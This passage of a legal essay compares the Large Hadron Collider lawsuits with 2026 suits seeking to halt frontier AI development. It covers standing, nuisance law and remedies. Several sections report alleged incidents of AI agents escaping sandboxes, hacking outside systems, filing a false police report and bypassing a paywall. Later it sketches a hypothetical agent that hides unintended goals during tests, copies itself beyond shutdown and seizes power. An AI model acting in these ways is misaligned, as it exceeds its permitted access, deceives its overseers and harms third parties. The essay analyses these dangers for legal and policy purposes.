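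The questions are much better suited to deciding whether someone else should check the work. Two proposals for such a check don't require a judge to understand black holes. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who wrote about RHIC, proposed two teams of experts, one to assess the risk as objectively as possible and another to argue that the experiment is dangerous. Kent wanted independent experts to assess the risk before anyone built the machine.

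### Two courts that acted

American courts have sometimes stopped an activity even though the danger was uncertain. Johnson's favourite example is the Kentucky mining case *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & O. Ry. Co.*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 1946. The facts were less extreme than the ruling's famous line about refusing to gamble with human life "at whatever odds" suggests.

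The mining engineers who testified split four to four. Nobody disputed the underlying facts or the experts' honesty, so the appeals judges decided they were as able as the trial judge to choose between the two predictions. The judges had photographs of the steep cliff above the railway, and part of the mountainside had already slid onto the track 600 feet away.

The precaution was also cheap. The order covered at most 30,000 tons of coal, on which the operator expected to make about 50 cents a ton and the landowner 10 cents:

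30,000 × $0.60 = $18,000

The company could keep mining elsewhere on the site, where more than 100,000 tons remained. The Sixth Circuit treated the balance of harms as a secondary consideration, but found that the injunction would do the company little harm. A year's delay to the LHC would have put much of CERN's annual budget, more than $900 million, to little use. *Harris Stanley* shows that a court can act before anyone is hurt and while experts disagree, but not that it would do so however much harm an injunction would do, or for a kind of accident that has never been observed.

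The second example is closer to the collider because it concerned a new technology. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, wanted to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans to protect them from frost. It would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms to go ahead with approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The activist Jeremy Rifkin, his Foundation on Economic Trends and several others sued under NEPA. In May 1984, about a week before the test was due, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked it, along with any other release that NIH might approve, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984).

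The D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) upheld the order blocking the California test until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment, but lifted the ban on other releases as too broad. The judges quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", but they only had to decide whether NIH had examined the danger carefully enough, without estimating the probability themselves. NIH's own 1976 impact statement helped the plaintiffs, because it had warned that an escaped organism might find a place to live, multiply and keep spreading after the experiments stopped. NIH had banned deliberate releases that year, but in 1978, without writing a new impact statement, it gave its director power to allow them.

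The injunction delayed the research to allow time for a study but did not end it. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for a test of altered bacteria. Lindow's team sprayed its potatoes in 1987, and no disaster followed.

*Heckler* is the best American model for a collider case, since the court reviewed the quality of the study and left the biology to others. But the suit worked because NIH could forbid the experiment, and no American agency could forbid CERN's. The result would also be harder to repeat after two later Supreme Court decisions. In *Winter*, the Court noted that the plaintiffs were ultimately asking for an impact statement, not for an end to sonar training. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms*, a 2010 case about genetically engineered alfalfa, it held that a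 breach of NEPA does not by itself justify an injunction and that a plaintiff must satisfy the full test, which includes showing irreparable harm.

### Sunstein's principle

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, was a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. He argued that its strong form forbids everything, because doing nothing has risks of its own. But in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he defended a narrower version, under which governments should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they can't reliably estimate how likely it is.

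Under the mildest version of this, officials only have to multiply small probabilities by large losses and take the answer seriously, as Posner did. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, as people do when they pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The strongest, called maximin, is for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. Officials then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the collider, maximin would mean leaving the machine off, since the worst result of doing so is lost knowledge and wasted money.

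Sunstein limited the principle in ways that weaken this conclusion. Officials have to count the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates, and should choose the cheapest measure that works. Maximin also makes sense only for scenarios plausible enough to take seriously. Otherwise anyone could trigger it by describing a terrible outcome, as in Pascal's mugging. A judge would therefore still have to decide whether the black-hole warning was credible. The principle is also advice to governments and legislatures, and an American judge could not enforce it unless a statute authorized it.

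Its preference for measures that impose little burden may be its most useful part for a collider case. A ban would have prevented any discoveries at the LHC, while an independent review would have imposed very little burden. Plaga's proposal to raise the energy in small steps falls between the two, since it would have slowed the physicists without stopping them.

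## 2026: claims of AI catastrophe reach the courts

In 2026 the fear that AI could kill everyone came up in three California cases. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned a promise he said the company had broken, and the prosecution of the activist Wynd Kaufmyn concerned a blockade of OpenAI's office. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked for a court order to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI, a request much closer to what the collider's opponents had wanted.

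### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in federal court in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a commercial business. The trial before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers began on 27 April 2026. The court dismissed the case on 18 May because Musk had filed it too late.

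The danger of AI was part of the background to this dispute, since Musk said he had backed OpenAI partly because he feared what other companies would do with the technology. But the dismissal, like most of the collider rulings, did not settle whether that fear was justified. Deadlines for suing are less of a problem when a company is still creating the danger.

### The blockade and the necessity defence

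Kaufmyn is a member of Stop AI, a protest group whose supporters blockaded OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Her conviction followed in June 2026. The natural defence for a protester in her position is necessity, the claim that she broke the law to prevent something worse. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant has to prove that each of these things is more likely true than not:

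- She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her act did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent.
- She believed that the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too.
- She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A jury considers the defence only if a judge first decides there is enough evidence on every point for the jury to accept it.

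To use the necessity defence, an AI protester has to show that a reasonable person could have believed her act necessary, not that AI will destroy humanity. Alarming warnings from the heads of the AI companies help her do so. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office served Altman with a subpoena on stage in a San Francisco theatre. The office described him as a potential witness in the protesters' case.

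The other requirements are much harder to meet. An emergency usually means a harm about to happen, but an AI disaster may be years away. A blockade also delays some employees for a few hours without stopping any computers. Above all, a protester can vote, lobby or sue. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the necessity defence of protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. The court reasoned that petitioning Congress is always a legal alternative, even if Congress is unlikely to listen. That ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, and Stop AI, unlike the Tucson protesters, targeted the company whose work it opposed, but a prosecutor could make the same argument.

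A conviction in such a case reveals little about what the judge or jurors thought of the danger. If the judge keeps the necessity defense from the jury, the verdict shows only that the jurors found the defendant did what she was charged with. If the jurors do consider the defense, they may reject it just because she could have gone to court instead, and they don't give reasons for their verdict.

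### Four nonprofits against five companies

Four nonprofits did go to court. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. SpaceX appears through two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk, who had sued OpenAI, now runs one of the businesses that the nonprofits want to stop. The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and the organisation Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

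The suit is in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a news report on the filing, lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence, which the plaintiffs define as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains, or superintelligence;
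- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The list includes both events that the plaintiffs say have already happened, such as hacking, and products that the companies are still trying to build. The two raise different legal problems.

### How an unfair-competition law might apply

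Because no American statute forbids a company to build superintelligence, the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". People who sue under the UCL needn't be competitors of the business. The word "unlawful" lets them treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition, often even when that other law gives private citizens no right to sue. The UCL also covers a business that "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so a judge can act before the practice begins.

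The plaintiffs mainly borrow from public nuisance law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of harming public health and enjoyment, citing both past incidents and future harm. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Ordinarily, a private plaintiff can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury that the rest of the public did not. The nonprofits can try to avoid that rule by suing under the UCL, but they must meet the UCL's own standing requirement.

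California courts have applied nuisance law to products as well as to smoke and noise. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The companies' knowledge of the danger was essential to the ruling, which helps explain why the nonprofits devote so much of their introduction to what AI executives have said about risk. But the lead paint was already on the walls, and doctors knew what lead did to children. For the most extreme harms in the AI case, the plaintiffs have to show that an event that has never happened is threatening enough to count as a nuisance now.

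A nuisance must also be unreasonable, meaning the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The companies will presumably point to the hundreds of millions of people who find their products useful. The plaintiffs can answer that a judge should weigh the benefits of the next, more powerful model rather than those of existing models.

The companies may get more help from a law that California passed in 2025 to deal with the same danger. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't forbid them to build anything. The California Supreme Court held in 1999 that nobody can use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted, so the companies could argue that the legislature permitted them to develop advanced AI by regulating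 how they do it. The plaintiffs have a reply, because the court also distinguished between making an activity lawful and merely failing to make it unlawful. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan looks more like failing to make development unlawful.

The hacking claim depends much less on nuisance. California already prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission, but "knowingly" is hard to apply when an AI agent acts without instructions. Another state law, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that it did not intend or foresee the attack, or that it did not cause any damage.

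### Who has standing under the UCL

Until November 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public, and some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair competition, so fear of being killed isn't enough by itself.

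The nonprofits answer that the AI companies have already cost them money. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they say they diverted resources from other planned work to address the acute harms threatened by each company's models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a suit by the California Medical Association against the insurer Aetna. Aetna had penalised doctors who referred patients outside its network, and the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours helping doctors deal with the policy. The court held that this time was enough for standing. It required that the organisation had been responding to a threat to a genuine, existing mission, and that the resources it used were separate from those spent on suing.

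Some plaintiffs fit this rule better than others. Public Citizen has campaigned on many consumer issues since the 1970s, so it can plausibly say that it moved staff from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn about AI, so it will have more trouble showing that doing so diverted its resources. Only one plaintiff needs standing for the case to continue, but that plaintiff will have to connect its spending to all five defendants.

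Under this rule, the nonprofits can get into court without proving how likely AI is to kill anyone, because the injury that gives them standing is a past expense. Walter Wagner had no similar injury to show the federal judges who rejected his appeal. Federal courts have become less willing to accept such spending as an injury. In the 2024 abortion-drug case, the US Supreme Court wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what a defendant does.

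### The incidents and the warnings

The complaint begins by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, got onto the internet and hacked another company's online platform. ABC News also reports that OpenAI's technology attacked another AI company that month. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI noticed only days later, and that several developers then investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events.

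They give four more examples and cite a press report for each. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's models allegedly sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder and got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

No judge has made findings about any of these allegations in this case. If the plaintiffs prove them, they will have evidence of real interference with other people's computers, a kind of harm that courts routinely deal with. But all the incidents described individually in the complaint's introduction involve OpenAI or Anthropic. A business is generally liable under the UCL for its own practices, so the plaintiffs will need separate evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

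All five companies or their leaders have issued warnings about AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25% in 2025. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind described artificial general intelligence as plausible by 2030 and as a possible cause of harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote more mildly about keeping humanity in control of superintelligence. Altman said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

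The plaintiffs use these statements to argue that the defendants concede the danger. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, and add that independent experts agree. A party's own statements are easier to use at a trial than other people's, because the rule against hearsay normally doesn't exclude them. But Altman made his remark months before OpenAI was founded, and Musk spoke of the demon when SpaceX built rockets and had no AI business. A judge might treat both remarks as personal opinions rather than admissions by the companies. Amodei's figure is recent and comes from a serving chief executive, but "really, really badly" could describe many outcomes short of extinction, and he gave no method for reaching the figure that a court could examine.

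The most recent statement came in the week of the filing, when Anthropic warned in the papers for its stock-market flotation that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so their lawyers have a reason to include remote ones. Even so, Anthropic would find it awkward to dismiss a danger as fanciful in court after telling investors it was material.

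### What a judge could order

The nonprofits are asking for an injunction, not damages, which private plaintiffs can't recover under the UCL. ABC News describes the request as an order to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The Reuters story in Claims Journal describes it as a bar on further development of the most advanced models, including products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The order ABC describes would be broader in practice, because it would also cover simpler models such as new spam filters. Neither account mentions withdrawing models already in use.

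The UCL allows a judge to make any orders necessary to prevent an unlawful practice. Nuisance injunctions can forbid things that are normally legal. In 1997 the California Supreme Court upheld an order that barred members of a street gang from appearing in public together within a four-block area of San Jose. The order covered a small area where residents had described violence and intimidation over a long period, and it applied to people the city had connected with the gang.

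The AI plaintiffs have a harder time matching the order they want to what they can prove. Their best evidence concerns agents that broke into computers. If they prove that, the obvious remedy is an order about how the companies test, contain and monitor agents, and perhaps one that keeps a model off the internet until an outside expert approves its safeguards. A ban on all further development only makes sense if the judge also accepts that the companies can't make more capable systems safe. That is why the plaintiffs allege that the systems are "black boxes" that nobody fully understands, and that no reliable method of controlling them exists. The main factual question in the case is whether the small incidents are early signs of a much larger failure, as the plaintiffs' argument requires.

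In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds credible evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls but considers the claims about existential threats speculative. He argues that the case supports mandatory independent audits and stricter controls on autonomous agents. A court could order something similar without deciding whether AI might end the world. The plaintiffs might regard that as a defeat, because companies could pass an audit and keep building superintelligence.

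### Responses and objections

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. None had filed a reply in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. ABC News notes that some of the industry's chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. Their support suggests that the companies won't simply deny the danger. But a company can support a slowdown and still object to a single trial judge deciding how much to slow down, and for how long.

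OpenAI has already made a version of this objection in another case. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is an essay by a plaintiff whose federal suit cited risks to Hawaii, including the loss of professional jobs. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The plaintiff was unwilling to leave the matter to politicians who had done nothing about it.

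California's courts have their own version of this doctrine. They can decline to act under the UCL if a case would require them to set complex economic policy or take over a regulator's work, or if an injunction would be too burdensome to supervise. A freeze on AI development seems vulnerable on all three grounds. A judge would have to decide when an update becomes a new model and how much an AI system may help its programmers before that counts as self-improvement. Plaintiffs can answer the first two objections by arguing that no regulator is doing this work, though California's 2025 law makes that harder to argue.

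Lawyers were doubtful before the nonprofits filed. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September, asked whether anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster in advance, and the lawyers answered "not so fast". Another objection is that an injunction would bind five companies but not their rivals, including those in China, and the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China. This objection weakens the case for a freeze if the danger is the technology itself, whoever builds it, but does little to answer the claim that a particular company's agents keep breaking into computers.

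### Other suits over AI development

State governments, which can sue without showing that they lost money, have also asked courts to restrict what OpenAI may build. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company in June over harm to children and misleading statements about safety. In September he asked for an order that would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without guardrails set by a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that any rules should apply to the whole industry. It has since said the pause ended on 1 October.

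Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints contain long identical passages and that the same lawyers helped to prepare them. The suits mainly concern claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, but the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. That condition is narrower than a freeze but may be no easier to satisfy, since there is no agreed test for alignment.

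In a September lawsuit, by contrast, the plaintiffs claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google broke the law by agreeing to slow down, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Companies that wanted to slow down together could therefore be sued whether or not they did so. An injunction ordering a slowdown would avoid that problem, because obeying a judge is not an agreement between competitors.

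### The position in December 2026

The nonprofits' suit has only just begun. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on 18 November, mentions no step after the filing, and no motion, hearing or ruling has come to light since. This is unsurprising, because defendants in California have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers. Even if the plaintiffs delivered the papers on the day they filed, the period would end on Saturday 12 December, so the first responses would be due on Monday 14 December. The two sides can also agree on a later date.

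The companies have the same 30 days to try to move the case to federal court. They generally can't do so just because some of the plaintiffs come from other states, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California. They would have to argue that the claims depend on federal law. OpenAI's experience in Florida is discouraging. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had returned that suit to state court. Moving the California case could also backfire. If a federal judge found that the nonprofits lacked standing under the stricter federal rules, the judge would usually send the case back to San Francisco rather than end it.

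If the case stays there, the companies will probably file a motion called a demurrer, arguing that the plaintiffs have no legal claim even if everything they allege is true. The judge would decide only whether nuisance law and the UCL can apply to the alleged incidents. If the suit survived, the plaintiffs could demand internal safety documents and question executives under oath. A judge alone would then make the final decision, because California gives no right to a jury in a UCL case.

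## Which parts of the collider rulings apply to AI

Most of the rulings against the collider's opponents would hardly weaken the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco, because those rulings depended on who owned the collider. CERN had immunity in Europe, and the plaintiffs in Hawaii had not properly served it. The governments that plaintiffs sued instead did not run the collider. The five AI companies have no immunity, do business in California and decide what to train. But the nonprofits still have to show that an unprecedented disaster is a real danger and that a court order would help prevent it.

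| Issue | Collider suits | AI suit in California | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | CERN, out of reach; governments with a small role | Companies that control their own products | AI plaintiffs |
| Law | NEPA, which covers only federal agencies; Germany's duty to protect | Unfair-competition and nuisance law, which cover private business | AI plaintiffs |
| Injury | Fear of a future disaster | Money already spent; break-ins already recorded | AI plaintiffs |
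| Cause | One machine and one physical process | Many steps, users and developers | Collider plaintiffs |
| Remedy | One machine to switch off, if a court could reach its owner | Five developers out of many | Neither |
| Evidence | Experts nearly unanimous that the machine was safe | Experts divided; warnings from the developers themselves | AI plaintiffs |

The least secure of the AI plaintiffs' advantages is the legal one, because they need a judge to treat developing a product as a nuisance based on what later versions might do.

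### Nothing like the cosmic-ray argument

CERN could tell its critics that nature had already produced stronger collisions than the LHC's, and that old white dwarfs had survived them. AI developers instead have to argue from weaker systems to stronger ones. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.) One limitation the company lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

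The difference matters most to a judge who distrusts the defendants. In the collider cases, that judge could have asked an astronomer with no connection to CERN whether the white dwarfs existed. In an AI case, most of the evidence about the newest models is held by the companies that make them. But every new technology lacks a proof of safety at first, and it is a mistake to treat that lack as evidence of danger, as Rainer Plaga did in his second objection to the collider.

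### Cause, rivals and the cost of a freeze

The black-hole scenario needed several unlikely facts about physics to be true, but no human decisions after the machine started. An AI catastrophe could involve a company that trains a model, customers who use it, a criminal who misuses it and officials who fail to respond. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* reprints the Ninth Circuit's ruling, in which the judges asked whether the injury came from "the independent action of some third party not before the court". A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help is such a third party, but an AI agent is not, because the law does not treat it as a person. A company can therefore blame a malicious customer more easily than its own runaway software.

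Rival developers are a bigger problem, because the order would not bind them. How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that six companies each have a 2% chance of losing control of a system with fatal results, and that the chances are independent. (The figures are only for illustration.) The combined risk is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%

Stopping five of the companies leaves a 2% risk, so the order removes most of the danger. But if the danger lies in the technology itself, whoever first builds a capable enough system would lose control of it, and stopping five companies would only delay the disaster until the sixth built one. This is the more realistic case if the nonprofits are right that nobody can reliably control these systems, so their best argument about danger weakens their argument about remedy. They could reply that researchers would use the delay to look for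 a way to control the systems.

A judge would also struggle to say what the companies must not do. In Germany, Schröter could ask for a limit on the energy of the beams. AI has no single switch-on for a court to forbid, because a model can become more capable through a new training run, later adjustments or better software around it. The company may not know what the model can do until after those changes.

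Delaying the collider would have cost money and knowledge. Delaying AI might also cost lives, if better models would have sped up medical research. Suppose that a year's freeze would cost 100,000 lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the freeze would still save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

100,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1 in 82,000

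AI executives have quoted far higher probabilities than that. The result depends almost entirely on the probability, as it did in Richard Posner's calculation about the Long Island accelerator. The companies would therefore do better to dispute the probability, or to argue that a freeze would not lower it, than to list the benefits of AI.

### What AI researchers believe

The German judges described the collider's critics as a minority who claimed only that nobody had refuted them. AI companies could not easily describe the warnings about AI that way.

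The most useful survey for the plaintiffs is from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar. The median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for a fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many of the questions took the perspective of people who already expected a catastrophe. If others declined for the same reason, the median among everyone invited is probably lower.

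The companies would prefer a survey by University College London, whose results came out soon after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%. AI alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%.

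The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud next year. The British survey shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but it didn't ask how likely they thought it was. A judge deciding whether a danger is credible needs an estimate of its likelihood. The 2023 survey asked for one, but the answers are opinions, and most respondents had no method for calculating such a number.

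Judges in the Swiss and German climate cases could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a report by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. It describes how people might lose control if AI systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, but says experts disagree widely about how likely this is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report also says that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

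That was in February, five months before OpenAI's agents escaped. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed how to assess the risk of losing control of AI as a problem that still needed research. So governments and scientists take the danger seriously enough to study it, but do not yet agree on how to measure it.

### METR's reviews

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's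 safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Both sides could call these reviewers as witnesses. The companies would stress the word "low", while the plaintiffs would point out that the reviewers based it on the model's limited ability. That reason no longer holds when the next model is more capable, and the next model is the one the plaintiffs want to stop. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument. However, the reviewers called their own work "relatively lightweight" and had used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

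METR had much more access for two reports it published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

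### The sceptics' case

The best argument for a defence lawyer comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a physicist can sometimes calculate a probability from a theory. But there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and no accepted theory predicts one. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, even when they average the answers of thousands of people.

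In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also thought people could keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

The faster progress METR measured counts against the slow timetable, at least inside the laboratories. The break-ins of 2026 show that some companies had not applied the familiar methods well, but not that those methods can't work. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which its models hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as a sign of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter. If the company's first explanation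 was right, better engineering might be enough, and the incidents are weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. None of this affects the argument about probabilities, which a court would still have to answer.

### Would an AI warning be coherent enough for the German court?

The German judges would first ask for a specific warning. Suppose a plaintiff warns of a company that lets AI agents do much of its research. One agent has goals that nobody intended, hides them during tests and uses its access to set up a copy of itself that the company can't shut down. The copy then gains enough money, computing power and influence to kill or permanently disempower humanity.

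The first part of this is a danger that developers already let outsiders investigate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that agents inside AI companies might start operating without authorisation, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The two sides might argue over the German standards like this:

| Standard | Plaintiffs | Developers |
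|---|---|---|
| No general distrust of science | The warning names a kind of system and a way it could fail | Calling every advanced model a "black box" is general distrust |
| Deals with counterexamples | Models that behave well in tests may have recognised the tests | Then good behaviour could never count against the warning |
| Argues at a professional level | Leading researchers and the developers themselves discuss it | Anthropic's experts discussed it and rated the risk low |
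| Fits established knowledge | No accepted result rules it out | The field has few accepted results, so this proves little |
| A chain of causes others can test | Outsiders can test for deception and escape | Nobody can test the step from escape to extinction |

The developers make a good point about counterexamples. The court rejected Schröter's complaint partly because she protected her warning from any possible test, and claiming that "the model was only pretending" can do the same. But researchers can investigate whether a model recognises tests, and Anthropic lists among its report's limitations the possibility that its models do so more often than it believes. The plaintiffs would meet the standard of testability if they said what result would change their minds.

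Plaintiffs would have more trouble with the last step, from escape to extinction. An escaped agent needs far less capability to break into a website than to defeat every attempt to stop it. A German court would probably accept the warning about escape as coherent, but it could reasonably accept or reject the warning about extinction. The Bundesverfassungsgericht also held that a plaintiff cannot rely on isolated warnings, but this would not be much of an obstacle in an AI case.

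If the whole warning passed, the state of science would have to "practically exclude" the disaster, and a "low" risk rating would not meet that standard. Even so, a suit against the German government would probably fail. The government could point to the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The plaintiffs would then have to show that this protection was completely inadequate, and a court that can't measure the danger would struggle to reach that conclusion.

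### Is it a credible threat in the Ninth Circuit?

The nonprofits may not need to meet the federal rule on injury, since California's courts accept the money they have spent as a basis for suing. The federal rule would matter if another plaintiff sued in federal court over the fear of extinction, as Walter Wagner did.

Wagner had no estimate of the probability. An AI plaintiff could start with the survey's 5% and compare it with the 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer that the D.C. Circuit accepted in 2006:

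0.05 ÷ 0.000005 = 10,000

By that comparison, the AI risk is 10,000 times larger than it needs to be, and the harm is worse. The companies would reply that the cancer figure came from a model of how radiation affects skin, whereas the 5% is the middle value in a set of guesses. The 5% also covers AI from every developer, so it doesn't show how much risk Google or Meta adds. A 5% chance over an unknown number of years might also fail the Supreme Court's 2024 requirement that an injury be likely to occur soon.

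The result changes if the plaintiff fears being hacked by an AI agent. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow its development of models, after an agent it was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A business in Hugging Face's position has a real injury, but to get an injunction in federal court it would also need to show that the injury is likely to happen again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers would probably choke him again. The nonprofits allege that developers have investigated thousands of incidents, which would make another incident likely but would not show that any particular victim is likely to be hacked again.

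A federal judge would probably find a credible threat of further cyberattacks, at least if AI agents had attacked the plaintiff repeatedly. The judge would probably call the fear of extinction speculative, but would need to explain why in more than the one sentence the Ninth Circuit gave Wagner, because AI executives have described that danger as real.

### Johnson's questions for the developers

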